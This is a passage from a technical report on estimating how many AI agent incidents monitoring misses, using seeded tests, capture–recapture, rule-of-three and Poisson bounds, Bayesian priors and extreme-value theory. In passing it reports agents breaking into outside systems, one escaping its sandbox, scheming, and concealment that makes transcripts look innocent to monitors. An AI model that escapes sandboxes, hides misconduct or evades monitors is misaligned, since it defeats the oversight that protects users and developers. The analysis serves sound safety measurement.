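Anthropic ran a small test of this kind by adding five transcripts to one day's traffic. The transcripts came from an internal exercise in which people played a misbehaving agent. The second stage of Anthropic's pipeline surfaced four of the five, which suggests that the stage has a sensitivity of 80%, but the lower confidence bound is only about 34%. Nine confirmed incidents would imply about 11 in total at 80% sensitivity and about 26 at 34%. The result applies only to the filter used that day, because Anthropic regularly updates its filters without measuring how many true positives the new version loses.

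More seeds would narrow the range, but they can't correct for seeds that are unlike real incidents. Anthropic tested two versions of its first-stage monitor on several sets of transcripts, including these two:

| Transcripts | Older version flagged | Newer version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, showing dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real, chosen for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

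The new version missed nothing in the synthetic transcripts, so a developer that looked only at those would overestimate it. On the real transcripts, it did worse than the old version by one transcript, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Constructed incidents are often more blatant than real ones because the people who write them want the misbehaviour to be unmistakable. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant incidents and 20% of subtle ones. A test that uses only blatant incidents will give a sensitivity of 95%, but if half of the real incidents are subtle, the true sensitivity is 57.5%. Nine confirmed incidents would then imply a total of about 16, rather than the nine or 10 implied by the test result.

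Replaying real incidents avoids some of this artificiality, but known incidents are probably easier to find than average, because somebody has already detected them. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts can be read as a test of this sort, because it found all four of the break-ins the company already knew about. Finding four out of four gives a lower bound on sensitivity of about 47%, which would allow for eight or nine incidents in total. Even this bound may be too high, because Anthropic designed the scan after it had found the four incidents, and all four occurred in environments built by the same partner. Detecting them is weak evidence that the scan would find an incident of a different kind.

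### Comparing two detection channels

Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed incidents without seeds. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists adapted the method to count cases of disease, and *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* gives the unknown sensitivity of disease surveillance as one of the main reasons.

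For agents, one catch could be the incidents that the monitor found and the other the incidents that employees reported. If the monitor found *n*₁, employees reported *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose the monitor found 12 incidents and employees reported nine, with six in common. The monitor caught six of the nine that employees reported, so its sensitivity appears to be two-thirds. If it also caught two-thirds of all incidents, there were 18 in total. The two lists contain 15 different incidents, so the monitor and the employees both missed the other three.

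The Lincoln–Petersen formula is biased when the counts are small, and it gives no answer at all if the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's version reduces the bias:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

In the example, this is 13 × 10 / 7 − 1, or about 17.6. *Hepatitis A surveillance* used Chapman's formula to estimate how many cases two reporting systems had missed, together with this 95% interval:

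*N* ± 1.96 × √[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))]

For the agent example, the interval runs from 12.8 to 22.4. The developer already knows of 15 incidents, so the useful range is from 15 to about 22. Dividing each channel's count by the estimated total gives a sensitivity of 68% for the monitor, 51% for employees, and 85% for the two together.

The method depends on recognising when two records describe the same incident. This can take some investigation, because an employee might report "missing files on Tuesday" while the monitor flagged a command issued on Monday night. If the developer failed to match one of the six pairs, the overlap would fall to five and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would rise from 18 to 21.6.

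The two channels also need to cover the same activity. The monitor had no chance of catching an incident from an unlogged run, such as the deleted jobs described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, so the developer should leave any such incident out of the formula.

### Channels that miss the same incidents

Capture–recapture assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Agent incidents will often violate this assumption, because both the monitor and employees can more easily detect an incident in which something visibly breaks than one in which an agent copies data it shouldn't have without visibly breaking anything.

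In the following example, the monitor catches 80% of noisy incidents and 20% of quiet ones, and employees report 60% and 10%. The counts are averages:

| | True number | Monitor finds | Employees report | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Quiet | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 14 | 10 |

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 20 × 14 / 10 = 28, but the true total is 40. The lists contain 24 different incidents, so the developer would think that four were missing when 16 were. Estimating the two groups separately would give the right answer on average, but a developer would usually find no quiet incidents on both lists, and the formula needs that overlap.

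The error can be arbitrarily large. A developer would expect the earlier counts of 12, nine and six from 18 incidents if the monitor caught two-thirds and employees reported half, but also from 100 incidents if neither channel could detect 82 of them. The estimate is about 18 in either case, and the narrow interval around it doesn't reflect the possible error.

Communication between the channels can also bias the estimate. If alerts from the monitor led employees to report three more of the incidents it had found, their count would rise to 12 and the overlap to nine, and the estimate would fall from 18 to 16. If employees did not report three incidents because they saw that the monitoring team was already handling them, their count would fall to six and the overlap to three, and the estimate would rise to 24. The developer can reduce both effects by recording what each channel found before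 sharing anything between them.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that with only two lists, nobody can directly test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources, although it found only one study that had used three. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, the estimated number of breast cancer cases was 958, 814 or 766, depending on which two of the three sources were paired. Checking against the third source showed that the two behind the highest estimate were not independent. Treating those two as one source and pairing it with the third gave about 803.

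Computer records, such as network logs, could serve as a third channel for detecting incidents caused by agents. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the environments where its models broke into outside systems, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Network logs record connections whether or not the transcript looks suspicious, so they are less likely to miss the same incidents as a transcript monitor. But they would contain little evidence of damage an agent did without using the network, and the estimate would still leave out any incident that all three channels missed.

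### Severity and the chance of detection

Severe cases are usually easier to detect. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, the researchers expected surveillance to miss mainly milder cases of whooping cough, which are less likely to be tested and reported. Agent incidents probably follow the same pattern when severity means visible damage, since an employee is more likely to notice a missing database than a missing file.

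The pattern may reverse when severity depends on the agent's conduct. An agent that hides what it did, or gives a convincing justification for it, has behaved worse than one that makes a mistake, but its transcript may look more innocent. Anthropic found that an offline monitor would probably have missed the known incident that concerns the company most. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to assume that a monitor's average sensitivity applies to the worst incidents.

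Applying the monitor's average sensitivity to every incident can hide most of the severe ones. Suppose a log contains 100 moderate incidents, of which the monitor catches 90%, and 10 severe ones, of which it catches 30%. Staff confirm 90 moderate incidents and three severe ones, so the overall sensitivity is 93 out of 110, or about 85%. Dividing the three severe incidents by 85% gives an estimate of 3.5, about a third of the true number. The tail of the severity distribution also looks too thin, because severe incidents appear to be one-thirtieth as common as moderate ones when they are one-tenth as common.

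A developer therefore needs to estimate sensitivity separately for each level of severity, by seeding incidents at each level. This is hardest for the most severe incidents, because there are few real examples to copy. If staff confirmed three out of five seeded severe incidents, the lower bound on sensitivity would be about 19%, and three confirmed real incidents could then mean that as many as 16 had occurred. The true uncertainty is wider, because fixing sensitivity at its lower bound ignores chance variation in the number of real incidents confirmed.

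### Is misbehaviour usually visible in the logs?

These worries may be overstated, because the misbehaviour people have seen in today's agents is mostly crude and driven by the task. An agent gets stuck, takes a shortcut it shouldn't, and leaves the evidence in its transcript. METR observed that routine monitoring could have caught every incident in its catalogue, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four break-ins. If most incidents are like these, a competent monitor that reads every transcript may miss very few.

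Anthropic also argues that if a model has the same small probability of attacking at each of many good opportunities, there is at least a 63% chance that it will either never attack or attack more than once. Repeated attacks give the monitor several chances to catch the model. If the monitor catches half of all attacks and its misses are independent, it has about a 3% chance of missing five in a row.

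This argument is weaker for rare behaviour. The 63% includes the possibility that the model never attacks. In Anthropic's calculation, the model averages one attack over all its opportunities, so a model that has attacked once has about a 42% chance of attacking again. If the average is a tenth of an attack, that chance falls to about 5%. Repetition also doesn't help if the monitor misses every attack for the same reason. Catching one attack out of five is enough to show that a problem exists, but not to estimate how often it happens.

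METR's observation can't establish a monitor's sensitivity, because the catalogue contains only detected incidents. If agents had caused another 400 incidents and hidden every one, the catalogue would be the same. Even if its 44 cases were a random sample of all incidents, finding no effective concealment among them would be consistent with about 7% of incidents being well concealed.

An incident can also be visible in a log for months without anyone finding it. Casar notes that the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins known at the time went undetected for roughly three months, and the one from January was found after about seven. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A developer's estimate of sensitivity has to include the chance that a monitor or a person reads the transcript. If a monitor recognises 95% of the incidents it reads but reads only a tenth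 of the transcripts, it will catch fewer than one in ten incidents.

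## What zero or a handful of incidents can show

A developer may search months of logs and confirm no severe incidents, or only three or four. That count still limits how high the true rate can be. The limit depends on how many runs the developer searched, how many incidents its monitor misses, and how similar the runs were.

### Deriving the rule of three

The rule of three comes from finding the rate *p* at which *n* independent runs would all be free of incidents 5% of the time:

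(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After a million runs without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is three per million. If the developer expects 100 million runs over the next year, this record is still consistent with 300 incidents in that year.

The three comes from the choice of 95% confidence. At 99% it would be 4.6, and at 50% it would be 0.7. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study of self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. A developer could make a record with no incidents look four times better by switching to 50%, but the resulting bound can be too low half the time.

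Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. About 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the cars would need to travel 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

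### Exact limits for small counts

When the count isn't zero, the developer can find the limits from the Poisson distribution, which describes how the count of a rare, independent event scatters around its expected value *μ*. The chance of seeing *k* incidents or fewer is:

e^(−*μ*) × (1 + *μ* + *μ*²/2 + … + *μ*ᵏ/*k*!)

The upper bound is the value of *μ* that makes this chance 5%. A 95% interval has a lower limit as well, so it allows 2.5% for error at each end, and its upper limit is slightly higher than the upper bound:

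| Incidents counted | Upper bound on expected count | 95% interval for expected count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

Four incidents are compatible with an expected count from about 1.1 to 10.2. Dividing both limits by the number of runs turns them into rates, and the highest plausible rate is about nine times the lowest. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors would give roughly 0 to 8, which is too low at both ends. Kalra and Paddock suggest using exact limits when there are fewer than 30 events.

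Small counts are also poor evidence of improvement. Suppose a developer counts four incidents in one quarter and none in the next, with the same number of runs in each. The drop is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. If the rate hadn't changed, each of the four incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either quarter, so the probability that all four fell in the first would be 1 in 16 (about 6%).

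These limits are useful only if the developer also publishes the number of runs. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which examines published cases of agents acting against instructions, lists the AISI report as the only one with a figure for exposure, although Anthropic has also published how many transcripts it searched. The paper quotes OpenAI's warning that its incident reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

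### Allowing for missed incidents

If the monitor and reviewers together catch a share *s* of incidents, confirmed incidents occur at a rate of *p* × *s*. A count of zero limits this lower rate to 3/*n*, so the bound on the true rate is:

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *s*)

To show that the incident rate is below one in 10 million runs, a developer with a perfect monitor needs 30 million runs with no detected incidents. If the monitor catches 60% of incidents, the developer needs 50 million.

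OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised no alerts at the highest severity in tens of millions of runs. If that means at least 20 million runs, the upper bound on the rate of such incidents is 0.15 per million runs if the monitor catches every incident, and 0.3 per million if it catches half.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. If there were 10 such cases, for example, its sensitivity to cases like those would be at least 74%. But OpenAI reserves the highest level for behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an agent pursues a hidden plan. Employees are unlikely to notice such behaviour, so the 74% figure would not apply to it.

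The developer also has to allow for error in its estimate of *s*. If staff confirmed four out of five test incidents, the true sensitivity could be well below 80%. A cautious calculation splits the 5% chance of error equally between the count and the sensitivity. The expected number of confirmed incidents could then be as high as 3.7 and the sensitivity as low as 28%, which gives a bound of about 13/*n*, compared with 3.75/*n* if the sensitivity were exactly 80%. With the cautious bound, showing a rate below one in 10 million would take about 130 million runs with no confirmed incidents.

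### When runs are not independent

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. But one employee may start hundreds of runs with the same habits and permissions, and a scheduled job may repeat the same task every hour. If the first run in such a group is safe, the others probably are too, so they add less evidence than the same number of unrelated runs.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If the runs fall into clusters of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs in the same cluster, then:

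design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

The developer divides the number of runs by the design effect to get the effective number. For rare incidents, *ρ* has a simple interpretation: it is roughly the chance that a second run in a cluster contains an incident, given that the first one does. The table applies the formula to a million clean runs:

| Runs per cluster | *ρ* | Design effect | Effective runs | Upper bound per million |
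|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 690,000 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 168,000 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 51 | 20,000 | 153 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 300 |

With clusters of 100 runs and a correlation of only 0.05 within each cluster, the million runs provide about as much information as 170,000 independent runs. In the last row, the runs in a cluster all succeed or fail together, so the developer has only 10,000 independent observations, one per cluster.

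For a count of zero, the correction is conservative, because the design effect gives the smallest effective number of runs that any pattern of clustering with the same *ρ* could produce. Under the beta-binomial, a common model in which risk varies smoothly between clusters, the effective number of runs in the third row would be about a third of the actual number instead of a sixth, and the bound would be about 8.5 per million.

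*ρ* is hard to estimate because a log without incidents contains no information about how incidents cluster. The developer has to estimate it from milder events instead. In Transluce's public sessions, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, so strong clustering is plausible. The developer also has to decide what defines a cluster. If a million runs all use one sandbox configuration, a single flaw in it could affect every run, even if the runs are spread across 10,000 employees.

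When some runs contain failures, resampling is another way to calculate an interval. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents' safety, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks. It calculates intervals by drawing 76 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, taking every case from each one, recalculating the rate, and doing this 5,000 times. Drawing whole tasks accounts for the similarity between cases from the same task. Resampling can't help with a log that has no incidents, because every resample would also contain none and the interval would have no width.

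Failures may also cluster in time, for instance while a sandbox is broken. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with a second unknown, the chance that an execution fails when the previous one did. If that chance is *λ* and the failure rate is otherwise stable, *n* executions without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(*n* × (1 − *λ*)). When *λ* is one half, the developer needs twice as many failure-free executions to reach the same bound as when failures are independent.

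### The older results on the limits of testing

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago with aircraft and nuclear software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, and a single failure would still leave the rate very uncertain.

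Butler and Finelli at NASA also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. The first was to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. For six experimental programs, they calculated that testers would need tens or hundreds of thousands of years to find the last bug that programmers had to fix. Frequent bugs appear before rare ones, so each improvement takes longer than the one before. A developer that fixes the most common causes of agent incidents will face the same problem with the rarer ones.

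The second shortcut was to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure probabilities. If an agent attempts an attack in one run in 10,000 and a monitor misses one attack in 1,000, multiplying gives one missed attack in 10 million runs. But this assumes the two failures are independent, and the same unusual situation may both trigger an attack and cause the monitor to miss it. If the monitor missed every attack for this reason, the rate would be one missed attack in 10,000 runs.

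An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, supports this concern. In it, 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. A short record with no joint failures cannot establish independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a system has three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, about three joint failures would occur per 100 million hours. But even if the true rate of joint failures were one per 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal none.

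Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that neither testing nor proofs nor a good development process could establish extremely low failure rates in complex software before use. They noted that UK nuclear guidelines do not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers have to add separate protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

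Testing on a larger scale can shorten the time needed to measure how often a rare event happens. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars. Derek Jones questioned the use of only 100 cars in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years.

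This reply is stronger for agents, because a developer can run thousands at once. At 10 million runs a month, it would take three months to collect the 30 million runs without an incident needed for a bound of one in 10 million. A bound of one in a billion would still take 25 years.

Even with many more tests, a developer still has to recognise failures. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument and accepted that faster computers had made far more testing feasible, but pointed out that the main doubt then shifts to the test oracle, the method for deciding whether each result is correct. For agents, the oracle is the monitor and its reviewers. If there is a 10% chance that they can't recognise a certain kind of incident at all, no number of clean runs alone can raise the developer's confidence that such incidents are rare much above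 90%.

Littlewood and Strigini also denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required. A developer may be able to demonstrate an incident rate as low as one in 10 million for a heavily used coding agent, but not for an agent that runs a few hundred long experiments a month.

### Bayesian bounds and the choice of prior

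A developer usually knows something about a model before counting any incidents. In a Bayesian analysis, the developer expresses this knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution for the incident rate before seeing the data, and combines it with the count. This gives a direct statement about that particular model, such as "there is a 95% probability that the rate is below three per million".

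With no incidents in *n* runs, two standard priors give different answers:

- A flat prior treats all rates as equally likely at the start and gives an upper bound of 3/*n*, the same as the rule of three.
- The Jeffreys prior, a conventional choice for expressing little prior knowledge, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives 1.9/*n*.

The gap between the two priors' bounds shrinks as incidents accumulate. After four incidents, the bounds are 9.2/*n* and 8.5/*n*. With zero incidents, the developer could lower its published bound by more than a third by choosing the other prior, so it should name the one it used.

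The prior matters even more for forecasts. Under the flat prior, Littlewood and Strigini showed, a system that has run without failure for a given period has a 50:50 chance of surviving another period of the same length. More generally, after *n* clean runs, the chance that the next *t* are also clean is:

*n*/(*n* + *t*)

After a million runs without an incident, Littlewood and Strigini's uniform prior gives a 1% chance of no incidents in the next 100 million runs. The Jeffreys prior gives 10%. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that their prior was unrealistic, since an engineer rarely starts from complete ignorance.

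### When prior evidence can tighten the bound

Prior evidence can justify a tighter bound if it is separate from the runs being counted and concerns the same kind of incident. For example, if a developer has a million clean runs from normal use, adding 500,000 clean runs from a pre-release trial with the same model, tools and permissions lowers the bound from three incidents per million runs to two. An enforced technical limit can justify a larger change. If staff have verified that an agent's machine has no route to the internet, they have good reason to expect few attacks on outside companies, whatever the model would do with a connection.

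General confidence in the model is harder to convert into a number. Suppose a developer trusts its safety training enough to choose a prior equivalent to 30 million clean runs. The bound would start at 0.1 per million, and a million actual clean runs would lower it only to 0.097, so the result would come almost entirely from the developer's opinion of its own training.

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this objection with a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure. They ask what an observer must have believed before the test to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance, so the test raised the estimate by only four percentage points.

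*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that conclusions are very sensitive to the prior when there are few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference is the most developed response to this problem. Instead of specifying a complete prior, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is below one in 10 million". The method then uses whichever prior fits this belief and gives the least favourable result.

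Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The least favourable prior puts all the good outcomes at exactly one in 10 million, and all the bad ones just above one in a million, where a clean record is least likely to expose them. If *θ* is the starting confidence, then after *n* clean runs:

confidence = *θ* × e^(−*n*/10,000,000) / [*θ* × e^(−*n*/10,000,000) + (1 − *θ*) × e^(−*n*/1,000,000)]

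| Starting confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | none |

The rule of three requires three million runs. A well-supported starting confidence of 80% reduces that number by almost half, but a starting confidence of 50% doesn't reduce it at all. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make the testing of self-driving cars feasible if assessors already have fairly high confidence in them. The last row shows that the old objection still applies, since someone who starts out 95% confident needs no data. The method prevents the assessor from adding hidden assumptions, but the stated belief still needs supporting evidence.

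The original versions of the method required a record with no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to systems that occasionally fail. Records that include failures need enough detail about each one. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. They found that a log that records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A developer that logs "four incidents" without recording what the agents did could be too optimistic for the same reason.

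### Expanding use in stages

A developer doesn't need to establish a model's lifetime safety before anyone uses it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, far more than any test programme could cover. But at certification, regulators needed confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation. Six months without incident then supported confidence in a larger fleet over the next six, and so on.

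Under the flat prior, this process is slow. If the developer accepts a 10% chance of an incident in each stage, each stage can be only a ninth as large as all the clean runs before it. Growing from one million runs to 100 million would take about 44 stages. The aircraft argument allows faster growth because it adds evidence from design and verification that the software may contain no relevant fault. Such evidence is difficult to get for a language model, because nobody can check its behaviour completely, but it may be possible for simple software that blocks the agent's access.

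### New model versions

Strigini (2025) defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion in the mailing-list discussion and explained that their argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. AI developers break this assumption every time they release a new model. A developer with 10 million runs a month that replaces its model every two months can collect at most 20 million runs of each version. Even if none of those runs contains an incident and the monitor is perfect, the upper bound on the incident rate can't fall below 0.15 per million runs.

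Pooling clean runs from several versions reduces the upper bound, but the bound then applies to the versions' average incident rate, weighted by use. Suppose earlier versions produced 10 million clean runs and the newest has produced 100,000. The pooled upper bound is 0.3 incidents per million runs, but judging by its own runs alone, the newest version could have a rate of up to 30 per million. To apply the pooled bound to the newest version, the developer has to assume that this version, given its tasks and permissions, is no more likely to cause an incident than its predecessors were, and that the monitor is just as good at catching the incidents it causes.

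That assumption can fail when a model becomes more capable. OpenAI's long-horizon model kept trying where earlier models had given up, and it found a way out of its sandbox. The earlier models' incident-free runs gave little evidence about what would happen after many more hours of effort.

Discarding the old evidence entirely is also wasteful when two versions are nearly identical. The developer can count each old run as a fraction of a new one, but the result depends heavily on the fraction:

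| Weight given to each old run | Effective clean runs | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 15 |
| 10% | 1.1 million | 2.7 |
| 100% | 10.1 million | 0.3 |

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to give partial weight to evidence from an earlier context. In its example, a self-driving car has driven safely in winter and its operator wants to make a safety claim about summer. Hazardous conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Given this belief and some others about the failure rate, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

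The benefit also levels off. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from about 84% to 90%, and the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much further it can rise. A fixed weight of 12% would therefore be too high for a record of 10 million runs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also kept the car's software unchanged and left updates to future work. For a new AI model, the developer would have to justify the "no worse" belief without evidence as simple as a weather record.

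A developer could justify applying an argument about one model's risks to a later model by listing conditions the later model must meet. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) based its argument on Claude Opus 4 and specified when it would also cover later models with similar capabilities and risks. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions. To make the argument easier to apply to later models, the report left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use, which also avoids treating one model's clean record as evidence about the next.

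Even a long series of safe models is limited evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded *n* times out of *n*. Assuming no prior knowledge of the method's success rate and treating each product as an independent trial, they put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer whose last five models all met its safety target, this gives a 14% chance that the next one won't. The developer also may not know that all five met the target, because each had only a limited record.

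Repairs raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a developer finds one incident in two million runs, fixes the cause, and then sees a million clean runs. It could calculate the bound in three ways:

- Using only the runs after the fix gives three per million.
- Using all three million runs and keeping the incident gives 1.6 per million, if the fix made nothing worse.
- Using all three million runs and dropping the incident gives one per million, but only if the fix removed the cause completely and introduced no new problem.

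Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that running the system for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. If the developer retrains the model to remove the behaviour, it changes far more than one line of code, so the million runs since the change are the safest basis for its claim.

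## Extrapolating from milder events with extreme-value theory

A log with no severe incidents may still contain thousands of milder ones, which the rule of three does not use. Suppose two models each complete a million runs without a severe incident. Agents running the first model sometimes deleted files without permission, but never more than 10 at a time. Agents running the second occasionally deleted hundreds, and once 9,000. The rule gives both models the same upper bound of three severe incidents per million runs, although most people would worry more about the second.

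Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics meant to use this difference. It describes how quickly events become rarer as they become more extreme, and extends the pattern beyond the worst event on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of river levels.

Road-safety researchers face a similar problem to the developer's. Crashes at any one junction are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting, but near misses are common. Multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio of accidents to near misses is unreliable because the ratio is hard to keep stable, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out. Researchers therefore measure how close each near miss came to a crash, often using time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. They then fit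 a curve to the most extreme measurements and extend it to the point of collision, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses this approach to predict annual crashes without crash records. Suppose cameras record 200 near misses at a junction in 20 hours, and the fitted curve gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance of having been a crash. A year contains 438 periods of 20 hours, so the forecast is 438 × 200 / 100,000, or about 0.9 crashes a year.

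### Peaks over threshold

The method behind these forecasts, peaks over threshold, needs a number that rises as events get worse, such as the count of records an agent deletes without permission. The developer chooses a high threshold *u* and keeps only the events above it. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which they exceed *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the pattern of the ordinary events below. For an event that has passed the threshold, the chance that it also passes a higher level *x* is:

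chance = (1 + *ξ*(*x* − *u*)/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape *ξ* determines how quickly the chance falls as *x* rises. If *ξ* is positive, the tail is heavy, and very extreme events remain fairly likely. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(*x* − *u*)/*σ*), so every further step of size *σ* divides the chance by about 2.7. If *ξ* is negative, no event can exceed *u* + *σ*/|*ξ*|.

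Suppose one run in 1,000 passes the threshold, *σ* is 1, and an incident counts as severe if it exceeds the threshold by 9:

| Shape *ξ* | Chance of an excess above 1 | Chance of an excess above 9 | Severe incidents in 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 3.3% | 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 0.16% | 160 |
| 0 | 37% | 0.012% | 12 |
| −0.1 | 35% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001 |

The four tails are hard to tell apart near the threshold, where the developer has most of its data, but at the level the developer wants to forecast, the highest forecast is more than 300 million times the lowest.

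The forecast therefore depends on how well the developer can estimate *ξ*. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the estimate as approximately (1 + *ξ*)/√*k*, where *k* is the number of events above the threshold. With 100 events and a true shape of zero, the standard error is 0.1, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. An excess of 9 has a probability of about 0.6% if the shape is 0.2, but is impossible if the shape is −0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' shapes, the developer would need about 1,570 events above the threshold from each model.

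### Three ways to misread a tail

Zhou tested the method on four small language models. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each model's replies from 0 to 1, and Zhou fitted the tail of the scores. Three apparent findings turned out to be false.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make its tail much heavier, raising the estimated shape parameter *ξ* from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference in *ξ* shrank to 0.009. The pilot data had passed a standard test of whether the generalised Pareto distribution fits, so passing it doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of *ξ*.

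The scores caused another error because they can't exceed 1, and very toxic replies piled up just below that limit. Fits to the raw scores made the models' tails look extremely heavy, with *ξ* from about 0.9 to 1.2. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale with no upper limit, *ξ* fell to between −0.18 and zero. A monitor that rates agents' misconduct from 1 to 10 could distort the tail in the same way, because it has to give a 10 to both a serious incident and a catastrophic one.

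The choice of threshold also matters. A low threshold includes ordinary events that the formula doesn't describe, while a high one leaves too few events to fit. When Zhou compared the models at five thresholds, two models appeared to have clearly different tails at one threshold but not at the other four. A developer that tries several thresholds and reports the most striking result could unintentionally publish a finding that holds at only one of them. It is safer to plot the estimate across a range of thresholds and rely on it only where it stays roughly constant. Road-safety researchers have much more experience with the method, but *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) still describes choosing the threshold as a bottleneck.

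### The Gumbel-tail method

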